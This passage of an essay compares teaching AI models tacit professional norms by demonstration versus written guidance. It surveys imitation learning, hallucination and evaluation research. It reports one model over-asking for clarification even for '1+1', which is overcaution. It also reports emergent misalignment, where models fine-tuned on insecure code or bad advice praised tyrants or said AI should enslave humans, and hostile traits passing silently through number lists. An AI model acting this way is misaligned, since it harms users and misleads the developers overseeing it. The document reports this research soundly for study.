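shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

The shortfall is how far the model's expected score falls below the expert's. R is the highest possible score for a whole conversation, n is the number of recorded conversations, N is the number of different policies the model could represent, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The length of the conversation doesn't appear in the bound, so if a patient gives one mark for the whole consultation, a longer consultation is no harder to learn. If every turn earns a mark, R equals the number of turns, T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square. The two results don't conflict, because the older one takes the error rate per turn as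 given, whereas Foster and colleagues showed that, with enough recordings, this kind of training makes the model unlikely to depart from the expert at any point in a conversation.

Real doctors vary, though, and Foster and colleagues found that for experts who behave partly at random, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of their length in the worst case. A developer needs more recordings when the variation matters more. An oncologist who alternates between two equally kind phrases adds little difficulty, but one who sometimes gives the prognosis unasked adds a lot.

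The better bounds also assume that the model can match the expert. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it can't. They compared the trained model with the best one available and proved that, for any next-word training objective, the gap can grow at least in proportion to length. A model may be unable to match an expert because it lacks information the expert has. So leaving the tears out of the transcripts can make the model pause at the wrong moments and also let its mistakes accumulate.

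### Taking its own guess as evidence

A model that copies a better-informed expert can also draw false conclusions from its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on her choices, but never told where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half.

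When an oncologist who has read the scan report says "the cancer has reached your liver", her words are good evidence that it has. A model trained on transcripts that don't include the report may produce the same sentence as a guess and then base the rest of the conversation on it.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this in a game with five levers, one of them correct. The expert knew which lever was correct, while the learner had only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, a learner trained only on the expert's records picked a lever at random and kept pulling it for 2,000 turns, however often the feedback showed it was wrong, so it was right in a fifth of the games. A learner that took into account that its earlier choices were its own, not the expert's, matched the expert whenever the feedback carried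 any information.

Copying from records worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes and her records therefore looked more like the learner's own games. This is a reason to include consultations with mistakes in the collection. A recording in which a doctor misjudges how much a patient knows, notices and starts again shows how to recover from that mistake, which a flawless recording can't show.

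### Mistaking a correlate for a cause

Extra information can also make imitation worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two models learning to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the road. The other also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians.

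They found the same pattern in earlier experiments in a realistic driving game. A model that could see the car's recent path did better than one that couldn't on the usual check, which is predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations held out of training. But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and covering 145 units of distance against 269.

Like the light, many items in professional files appear only after someone has made a decision. If a prosecutor's office opens a victim-notification form only after deciding to charge, a model trained on complete files could learn to recommend charges whenever the form is present. It would do very well on old files but be useless on the bank clerk's case, where nobody has decided yet whether to charge. Developers can prevent this particular error by cutting off every file at the moment of decision.

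Subtler correlates need more work. De Haan and colleagues trained a model that could act on any subset of the available facts, found the situations where different subsets led to different actions, and asked the expert only about those. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. A developer could similarly change one fact in a file and ask the prosecutor whether her decision would change. No general solution has appeared since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix or time-consuming questions to an expert.

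### Learning to invent

Experts' answers rest on what they know. An oncologist who writes that a certain drug shrinks tumours in a third of patients has read the trial. A model that never absorbed the trial can't learn from her answer when to give that figure, but it can learn that a good answer includes a confident figure.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used multiple-choice questions to show that a model can learn what answers to hard questions look like. They arranged the training data so that the right answer to every question the model found unfamiliar was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the model answered well when the subject was familiar, but the less familiar the subject, the closer it came to guessing B half the time and C the other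 half.

The same mechanism can teach a model to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to questions unfamiliar to it with "I don't know", and it began to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. When they instead placed the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, the model gave that answer as often for things it knew as for things it didn't. An oncologist's "I don't know" in a transcript marks the limit of her own knowledge, which differs from the model's.

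Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used this to clean demonstrations. They split each training answer into separate claims and asked the untrained model five questions about each claim, twice over. If it couldn't recall the claim consistently, another model rewrote the answer without it, keeping the style and structure. About 79% of the factual claims remained. They tested the trained models on 500 people, places and other subjects, and on 500 biographies.

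| Training answers | Claims with support, general subjects | Claims with support, biographies | Refusals, general subjects | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 2 | 4 |
| Rewritten | 84.2% | 56.2% | 55 | 252 |

The cleaned model was more reliable partly because it wrote less. It refused to write half the biographies, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues also varied the share of claims in the training answers that were unknown to the model. Models trained with half the claims unknown did about as badly as those trained with all of them unknown, so removing only the worst examples may not achieve much.

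Some of this invention may have a different cause. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and make steadily more errors as they learn them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that the new facts damage similar facts already stored in the model. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. When the invented names resembled real ones, as "Bergadena" does, the model's accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 percentage points. When the names were random strings, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points, although the model had learned just as many new facts. If the model had only been picking up a habit of guessing, accuracy should have fallen by a similar amount in both cases.

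That is good evidence about forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues studied questions the model had never been able to answer, so there was nothing to forget. Both mechanisms are probably real, and they need different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, which cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new ones.

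Summaries written by doctors can also teach a model to make things up. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients and found statements that the accompanying notes didn't support. The doctors may well have known these things from treating the patients, but a model given only the notes would learn to add unsupported details. Fine-tuning on corrected summaries reduced these additions while keeping the key information. Each expert spent about 70 hours checking the doctors' summaries and another 100 written by models.

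Developers who want a model to learn the oncologist's manner can often separate it from her facts. They can put the chart and the trial results in the prompt, so that the model can read what her answer is based on, and delete any claims in her answer that neither the prompt nor the model's memory supports.

### Asking what "1+1" means

Demonstrations can also teach a model to overuse a behavior, even when every demonstration is accurate and sensible. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash, one of the company's language models, to show "appropriate agency", which included asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The team generated conversations in which a user made a vague request and the model asked what they meant. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

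Each example in the data looked reasonable, and a person reviewing the conversations one at a time would have approved them all. But the model asked a clarifying question in every example, so the data fitted "always ask" as well as it fitted "ask when the request is unclear". Philosophers discuss this kind of underdetermination using invented arithmetic, but a developer can run into it by accident.

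The team built a check that looks at many examples together:

1. A language model reads batches of conversations and lists structures, phrases or behaviours that keep recurring.
2. The team merges the lists, dropping any pattern that turned up in only one batch.
3. For each remaining pattern, a model counts how often it appears in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

The scan found two habits that each appeared in more than a fifth of the data: opening by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and opening by validating the user's feelings. The team removed the examples containing each pattern in turn and retrained the model. Filtering reduced both habits, but most of each remained. Direct openings fell from 52% of the model's answers to 41%, and validating openings fell from 26% to 20%.

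The team had suspected that opening replies by validating people's feelings led the model to endorse the delusions of simulated therapy clients. Removing those openings had no clear effect on this. The model had still picked up a pattern that the safety test didn't detect, which is a good reason to examine the data as well as test the model.

A collection of bad-news consultations has the same weakness as the clarification data, since every patient in it is getting bad news. A model trained only on these consultations might use the same grave tone with a patient who has a sprained ankle. The obvious remedy is to also record the same doctors giving good news and routine results. Google DeepMind's team found that mixing ordinary conversations into the training data helped a lot with problems of this kind, though they gave no separate figure for it. A written guideline can include its limits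 in a few words ("when the request is unclear"), while demonstrations convey a limit only if some of them show cases where the norm doesn't apply.

### Bad advice that spreads

Bad demonstrations can affect much more than the task they come from. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers did things like praise tyrants or say that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

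*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice, or reckless advice about extreme sports. These models gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A plausible explanation is that the models learn "be the sort of character who gives bad advice" because it is a simpler lesson than "give bad advice about medicine". OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some support for this. The affected models showed increased activity in an internal pattern that is also strong when a model reads the words of villains.

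These datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, whereas a hospital's recordings would contain it only occasionally. It is unclear whether a few careless or contemptuous consultations could have a similar effect. Still, the experiments give developers a reason to look for misconduct even in parts of the job that the model will never do.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is more encouraging. They kept the insecure code but had the user give a legitimate reason for requesting it, which was to use it in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples didn't become hostile in other contexts. Likewise, what a model learns from a file in which a prosecutor drops a strong case may depend on whether the file also records that the victim begged her to drop it.

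The damage can be repaired, at least in the laboratory. The OpenAI researchers returned an affected model to normal behaviour by fine-tuning it further on only a few hundred good examples.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often have one model write or tidy the demonstrations for another, as Google DeepMind's team did. The second model may then pick up traits from the first that no reader of the data could spot. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

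Worse traits spread the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become hostile through training on insecure code, the student gave hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If two models start from the same parameters, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output, whatever its subject, can't move the second further from the first and will generally bring it closer. Neither a person nor an unrelated model could read the owl preference in the numbers.

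Scanning for repeated patterns therefore doesn't protect against this. A developer who uses a model to clean up transcripts of consultations should choose one from a different family than the model in training, or first check how the cleaning model behaves. Consultations that doctors wrote or spoke themselves shouldn't pass on traits this way, because doctors don't share a language model's starting parameters.

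## How to test for a norm that nobody has written down

A developer who has trained one model on oncologists' consultations and another on a written guide still has to find out which gives bad news better. The usual method is to write a rubric and count how many of its criteria each model meets. But a rubric contains only norms that someone has managed to write down, so it may omit the one the developer hoped the consultations would teach. Other tests rely on how practitioners react to the models' responses instead of how they describe the norm, and these tests have different faults.

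### Why rubrics can favour written guidelines

Suppose the oncologists who wrote the guide also write a rubric with ten criteria, such as "asks how much the patient wants to know". They can't say how long a doctor should pause, so neither the guide nor the rubric mentions it. The model trained on the guide meets nine criteria. The model trained on consultations meets only seven, because the recorded doctors skipped steps that a particular patient didn't need. It also pauses at the right moments, but the rubric doesn't score that. The developer would conclude that written guidelines teach better, even though the scores only measure how closely each model follows the guide.

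The bias should be smaller when experts write criteria for one particular case. MYCIN's builders found that experts can often supply a rule only after seeing a case go wrong. Likewise, a doctor reading a sample conversation may notice that the reply should have asked whether the patient was alone, although she would never have thought to put that in a guide. Experts' criteria do seem to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which automated judges became about 27% more accurate when researchers replaced model-written criteria with expert-written ones.

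Experts can also try to cover a tacit norm with a vague criterion, such as "responds with appropriate warmth". *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on an overall impression. The developer may want an overall impression when testing for a tacit norm, but then the score depends mainly on the rater's own judgement and the rubric adds little.

To test a norm about what to leave out, a rubric needs criteria that subtract points. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two medical benchmarks in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. If a rubric only rewarded content, a model could tell a patient a prognosis she had asked not to hear without losing any points.

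Developers increasingly use rubrics for training too. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes work that turns weighted criteria into rewards. If the same experts write the training and test rubrics, they will probably leave the same things out of both, and the scores will keep rising without anyone noticing the omissions.

### HealthBench and the doctors who disagreed

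The best-known rubric test in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the test uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check whether each reply meets it.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they agreed on 77.5% of cases and split on 22.5%. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people who gave that answer at random at the same rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases.

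Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is a fairer measure of agreement because it gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met". Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. GPT-4.1, the automated grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Physicians disagreed most often over criteria about seeking more context, splitting on 30.0% of cases. Google DeepMind's model misjudged whether to seek more context when it asked what "1+1" meant.

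Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Writing fuller scenarios can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest is lasting disagreement between physicians and how much is each physician's own inconsistency. If the disagreement is lasting, there may be no shared norm for a model to learn, but physicians who are merely inconsistent may share a norm that they apply unreliably. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

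A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, so agreement between experts is not a strict ceiling on what a model can achieve, though researchers often treat it as one. Suppose that in every case 80% of doctors favour one of two verdicts. Two doctors picked at random will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a random doctor 80% of the time. This effect may explain a result in MedHELM, another set of medical tests, where a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas think the models were probably more consistent rather than wiser. Goldberg's regressions outperformed the psychologists they copied for much the same reason. A model could exceed the agreement between experts and still miss every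 exception that only the most perceptive fifth of doctors notice.

HealthBench now has a successor for questions that clinicians ask at work. It contains 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and its scores include an adjustment for length, since long replies can sway automated graders. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each case, as the abstract of *HealthBench Professional* explains. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a table of results from May 2026, lists these scores out of 100:

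| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59 |
| MDIA v1.0.53, the highest entry | 62.7 |

Physicians score lower than several AI systems on a test that physicians wrote. The systems' answers may be better, or physicians writing for other clinicians may lose points for leaving out what any trained reader would take for granted. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but other clinicians could tell by reading the answers without knowing who wrote them.

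Medical norms also differ between countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026) introduces a similar test for Chinese practice, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. A reply that covers too few of the criteria gets no credit, so a model can't reach a respectable average with inadequate answers.

### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models against its own standards for staff. In October 2026 it gave them 11 tasks from its work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

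In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

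Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Staff graded the work by hand, which avoids the risk that a model judge would favour answers like its own.

Epoch's standard is still a written rubric, so like HealthBench's, it could miss things. Its advantage is that the graders do this work themselves and would have to use the result, so they are likely to notice problems, even ones they hadn't listed. The chart is only one example of demonstrations failing to convey a norm, and Epoch didn't test whether a written style guide would have worked better.

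### Blind comparison

Practitioners can also compare two pieces of work without being given any criteria, which lets them apply norms they have never put into words. For example, an oncologist could read two replies to the same patient, without knowing where either came from, and pick the one she would rather hear from a colleague.

The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, uses a similar comparison. People compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

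These comparisons reflect judges' biases as well as their norms. Position alone can sway a choice, as it did in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, so researchers need to randomise the order of the replies. Judges may also reward polish, as the conference reviewers in Bao and colleagues' study may have rewarded good storytelling. Asking judges for their reasons helps to catch this, but the reasons may be mistaken, so researchers should record the choice first.

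A written reply is also only part of the job. Two equally good opening messages could lead to very different conversations, and an oncologist who sees only the openings can't tell which model would respond well when the patient gets angry.

### Collins's imitation game

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, developed a test in which the judge can ask follow-up questions. A member of a group questions two hidden people, one a member and one an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. In early trials, colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision were much worse at passing as colour-blind. Collins, who isn't a physicist, answered questions about gravitational waves, and so did a physicist. Of nine physicists who read both sets of answers,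 seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's and two chose Collins's.

A simple score is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / number of judges

which is 0 when judges do no better than chance. Collins's result works out at −2/9.

The game suits tacit norms because an insider can ask questions that manuals don't cover. An oncologist might ask what to do when a patient's daughter stops her in the corridor and begs her to keep bad news from the patient. If the reply sounds wrong, the oncologist can ask a follow-up question and see whether the next reply is better.

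A model might fail for reasons unrelated to the norm, though, such as answering too quickly or knowing too much about rare diseases. A developer can reduce this problem by delaying replies, limiting their length and comparing two models with each other, instead of checking only whether either passes as human. A model that passes might still behave badly, because the game tests what a person or model can say about a practice. Vaidyanathan's medical students could say what was right while doing something else on the ward. A model that had picked up doctors' derogatory jokes about patients might also pass more easily than one that hadn't.

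### Norms invented for the test

In all the tests so far, the researcher doesn't know exactly what the norm is. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing norms, so they know the right answer and the model can't have learned it in pretraining.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community, such as a café drawn on a grid, with 6 to 10 agents in all. A hidden norm forbids certain moves. For example, nobody may use one of the doors, or people must queue in a zigzag. Anyone can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender. The newcomer pursues its own goals for 200 steps and keeps a written guess about the norm. The researchers then freeze that guess and test the newcomer on new tasks where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means finishing the task without breaking the norm.

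Across 50 norms, the best model, Claude Opus 5, achieved 55.3% joint success. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 44.0% when it had to work out the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The best human players achieved 88.0%, which slightly overstates human performance because Li and colleagues counted the best performance on each norm.

The gap between 44.0% and 90.7% shows how much one accurate sentence can help. But Li and colleagues chose norms that fit in a sentence, so the result doesn't show what happens with a norm that experts struggle to state. The model also learned by watching and acting within a prompt, not by training on demonstrations.

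Models' guesses about the norms improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to stay a certain distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without punishment, but dropped the guess only when it was penalized itself. The set-up may explain some of this, since the models had a lasting record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else. A person with the same memory might also have neglected the compliant moves.

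Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, with four billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate version for each family of norms, so the model trained on queues was tested on new kinds of queue. The training rewarded correct answers instead of having the model copy demonstrations.

| What the model practised | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
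| Nothing | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choosing permitted moves | 2.0% |
| Judging other agents' moves | 0.0% |
| Choosing moves and judging others' | 13.7% |

The 13.7% success rate is seven successes in 51 test runs, three for each of 17 norms. Even after training, the models hardly revised their guesses when they watched others. A larger model might gain more.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether models can tell an enforced norm from a habit. A newcomer joined a group of models discussing hard exam questions, and the others shared their reasoning only if its messages followed a secret norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." Giving the newcomer a memory of past discussions wasn't enough, even with a leading model. The newcomer did better when an added component edited its messages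 to fit the group's, but results varied a lot by norm and model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some meaningless habits alongside the real norm. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. They kept copying the habits even when the researchers penalised it. A model trained on an admired oncologist's consultations could learn her favourite phrases along with her tact.

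Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added an irrelevant habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model still succeeded every time on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. This test was easier, because the model had already shown it could learn those eight norms and because a red X identifies the offending move. With "No response.", the newcomer has to guess which part of a message was wrong.

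Invented norms have no purpose, so nobody can guess them, but this also makes them a poor stand-in for professional norms. A model that understands why doctors pause could work out much of when to pause, but "brimble" has no underlying reason to learn from. Poor results on these tests are therefore better evidence of how well a model would learn a hospital's local customs than of how well it would learn to give bad news.

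### What a sound test needs

A fair comparison of demonstrations and guidelines needs judges who wrote neither. The judges should be practitioners who compare pairs of replies without knowing how each was produced, then say whether they would defend their choice to a colleague. Including some replies by respected experts would show whether the judges recognise good practice, and repeating some pairs would show how consistent they are.

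A rubric is still useful alongside the blind comparison, especially when the two disagree. If the judges prefer a model that scores lower on the rubric, the model may have learned something missing from the rubric, or it may only have a pleasing style. The researcher can ask practitioners to describe the difference and turn their description into a new criterion. If that criterion predicts the judges' choices on new cases, the researcher has a written version of the norm.

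The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of judges. Pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact can show whether a model responds to that fact, and cases where the norm doesn't apply, like the patient with a sprained ankle, can show whether the model applies it anyway. Some tests should be whole conversations with actors, so that a model has to respond to the consequences of its own mistakes. Both kinds of training should draw on the same experts for about the same number of hours, or the comparison may only show which one received more effort.

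Small studies can't detect moderate differences. If judges prefer one model in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the models might be equally good. If they prefer it in 240 of 400, the interval runs from about 55% to 65%. Twenty judgements of one scenario don't count as twenty independent comparisons, so researchers should report how many different scenarios and norms they tested as well as how many answers they collected.

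## Experiments that pit experts' explanations against their behaviour

A developer who wants a written guide to a tacit norm can ask experts to explain it, or have someone else infer it from what the experts do. Cho and colleagues compared guides made in these two ways, and the one based on behaviour worked better, mainly because it made replies kinder. Other researchers have trained models directly on a few examples of a person's writing, and people preferred the results to those they got by writing instructions. Both findings suggest that people are better at doing a thing than at explaining it, but they are much weaker evidence that a norm can't be put into words.

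### What four teachers told their interviewers

The experts' explanation came from an earlier project, *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studied an online service whose novice tutors taught maths to American primary school pupils by text message. One pupil thought that 15 − 6 was 11, and the tutor replied only, "That was a good effort." An experienced teacher who read the same exchange suggested counting down six numbers from 15, then counted down to 9.

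Two maths teachers spent several months helping the researchers write a guide:

1. The teachers rewrote about 20 of the tutors' replies at a time, to make them more useful and caring.
2. In regular meetings, a researcher asked what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why.
3. The researchers looked for patterns in the answers and turned them into three decisions, each with a list of options.
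4. The teachers tried the guide on new conversations and revised it until it felt natural. Two other teachers then checked it.

A tutor following the guide first decides what kind of error the pupil made, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misread question. The tutor then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and identifies its purpose, such as diagnosing the mistake. Experienced teachers used the guide on 700 conversations, recording their decisions and writing the reply they would have given.

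Wang and colleagues tested whether these decisions helped GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Other teachers compared each new reply with the novice tutor's original, without knowing where either came from. They rated which reply they preferred and which was more useful, caring and human, from −2 (the original is much better) to 2 (the new reply is much better).

| Who wrote the new reply | Average rating |
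|---|---|
| Experienced teachers | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, choosing its own options from the guide | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, with the teachers' choices | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, with no guide | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, with random choices | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did as well with its own choices as with the teachers', so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which decisions had to be made. The choices still had to be sensible, since random ones led to worse replies than having no guide. The teachers' own replies were still better than all the others, and Wang and colleagues warn that following the three steps may give someone only part of what experts know.

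### A guide drawn from 320 conversations

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations, as many as fit in its context window. Each included the last few messages before the pupil's mistake, the novice's reply and an expert's alternative. They asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues released their guide, so it couldn't have copied the guide.

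The guide it wrote has eight steps. The tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the pupil's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks that the pupil has understood, and ends with encouragement.

The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | Where the guide came from |
|---|---|
| No guide | – |
| Teachers' guide | The interviews, with three steps and lists of options |
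| General-knowledge guide | GPT-4o, without seeing any conversations |
| Conversation guide | GPT-4o, from the 320 conversations |
| Short conversation guide | GPT-4o, from the same conversations but limited to three steps |

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes under each condition. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

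In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes. The researchers scored these replies on usefulness and caring only, and subtracted each score from that of an expert's reply to the same mistake. A smaller gap means the novices did better.

| Condition | GPT-4o's score compared with no guide | Novices' gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0 | 0.84 |
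| General-knowledge guide | +0.43 | 0.48 |
| Teachers' guide | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| Short conversation guide | +0.62 | 0.46 |
| Conversation guide | +0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the conversation guide than with the teachers' guide. The conversation guide also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the teachers' guide did. Novices who used it scored slightly above the experts, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

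The effects were modest. In a simple regression, the guide that novices received explained about 1% of the variation in their gap to the experts. A similar regression showed no clear benefit from the teachers' guide over no guide at all. Even the comparisons with no guide may slightly overstate the guides' benefit, because the attention check asked people which steps had not been in their guide. The researchers dropped 13 of the 100 people who had the teachers' guide but only one of the 100 who had none, so careless participants may have stayed in the no-guide group.

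The conversation guide and the general-knowledge guide give the cleanest comparison, since GPT-4o wrote both in answer to similar requests but saw the experts' conversations only for the first. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.28 points higher with the conversation guide than with the general-knowledge guide, and the novices' replies scored 0.57 points higher. So the experts' behaviour contained something useful that GPT-4o hadn't included when it wrote from general knowledge.

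### Mostly kindness

When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the conversation guide scored higher than the teachers' guide by 0.448 points for caring, 0.170 for usefulness and 0.119 for sounding human, though the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among novices, the advantage in caring was 0.818, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant.

Cho and colleagues trace this to the wording of the guides. The conversation guide has an easy-to-follow step on acknowledging effort at the start of a reply and another step on encouragement at the end. About 60% of the novices' replies under this guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% under the general-knowledge guide, which has vaguer advice about tone near the end. The teachers' guide lists encouraging the pupil as just one of ten strategies.

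The four teachers could probably have said "start by acknowledging the effort", because the researchers had asked them to make replies more caring and so they knew that a caring tone mattered. But the interviewers asked what they noticed and how and why they wanted to react, and a teacher might not think to mention tone in answer to those questions. If asked how they usually begin a reply, the teachers might have quickly stated the norm, which would mean that they could put it into words but hadn't.

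The two guides also had different purposes. Teachers used theirs as a form for recording decisions about a particular pupil, while GPT-4o's reads like advice to a beginner. A novice who sees "Encourage the student" in a list of options could reasonably conclude that most pupils don't need it. Some of the conversation guide's advantage may therefore come from being written as advice.

It is also doubtful that praise set the experts apart from the novices. Wang and colleagues found that phrases such as "appreciate your effort" were typical of GPT-4 when it had no guide, and considered those replies superficial. They had located pupils' mistakes by searching for the tutors' stock phrases, including "good try" and "effort", so many of the novice replies that GPT-4o read must already have contained praise. The experts often praised pupils too, but then helped them with the problem. The people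 in Cho's study weren't working tutors, and may have benefited from a reminder to praise pupils, which the tutors on the platform didn't need.

### What follows from a better text

The better guide is a page of ordinary English, and it helped strangers within minutes. So the teachers had left out some of what they knew, but whatever the guide added to their account could be written down.

The study didn't test whether the page captured everything in the experts' behaviour. That would have required a condition in which GPT-4o replied with access to the conversations themselves. The study compares only two written guidelines, so it can't show whether guidelines or demonstrations work better.

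The researchers could also easily have tested the teachers' guide with one added sentence about acknowledging effort. If that had closed the gap, a developer could reasonably keep interviewing experts and just ask better questions.

Researchers could apply the method to the oncologist's pause by giving a model transcripts of many consultations by admired doctors and by beginners, and asking it what the admired doctors do differently. The transcripts would have to mark pauses and tears, as they would for training on demonstrations.

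### Doubts about the scores

GPT-4o wrote the guides, wrote the replies in the first study and scored the replies in both studies. One of its three written scoring criteria was caring, so a guide with two steps about being caring had an advantage.

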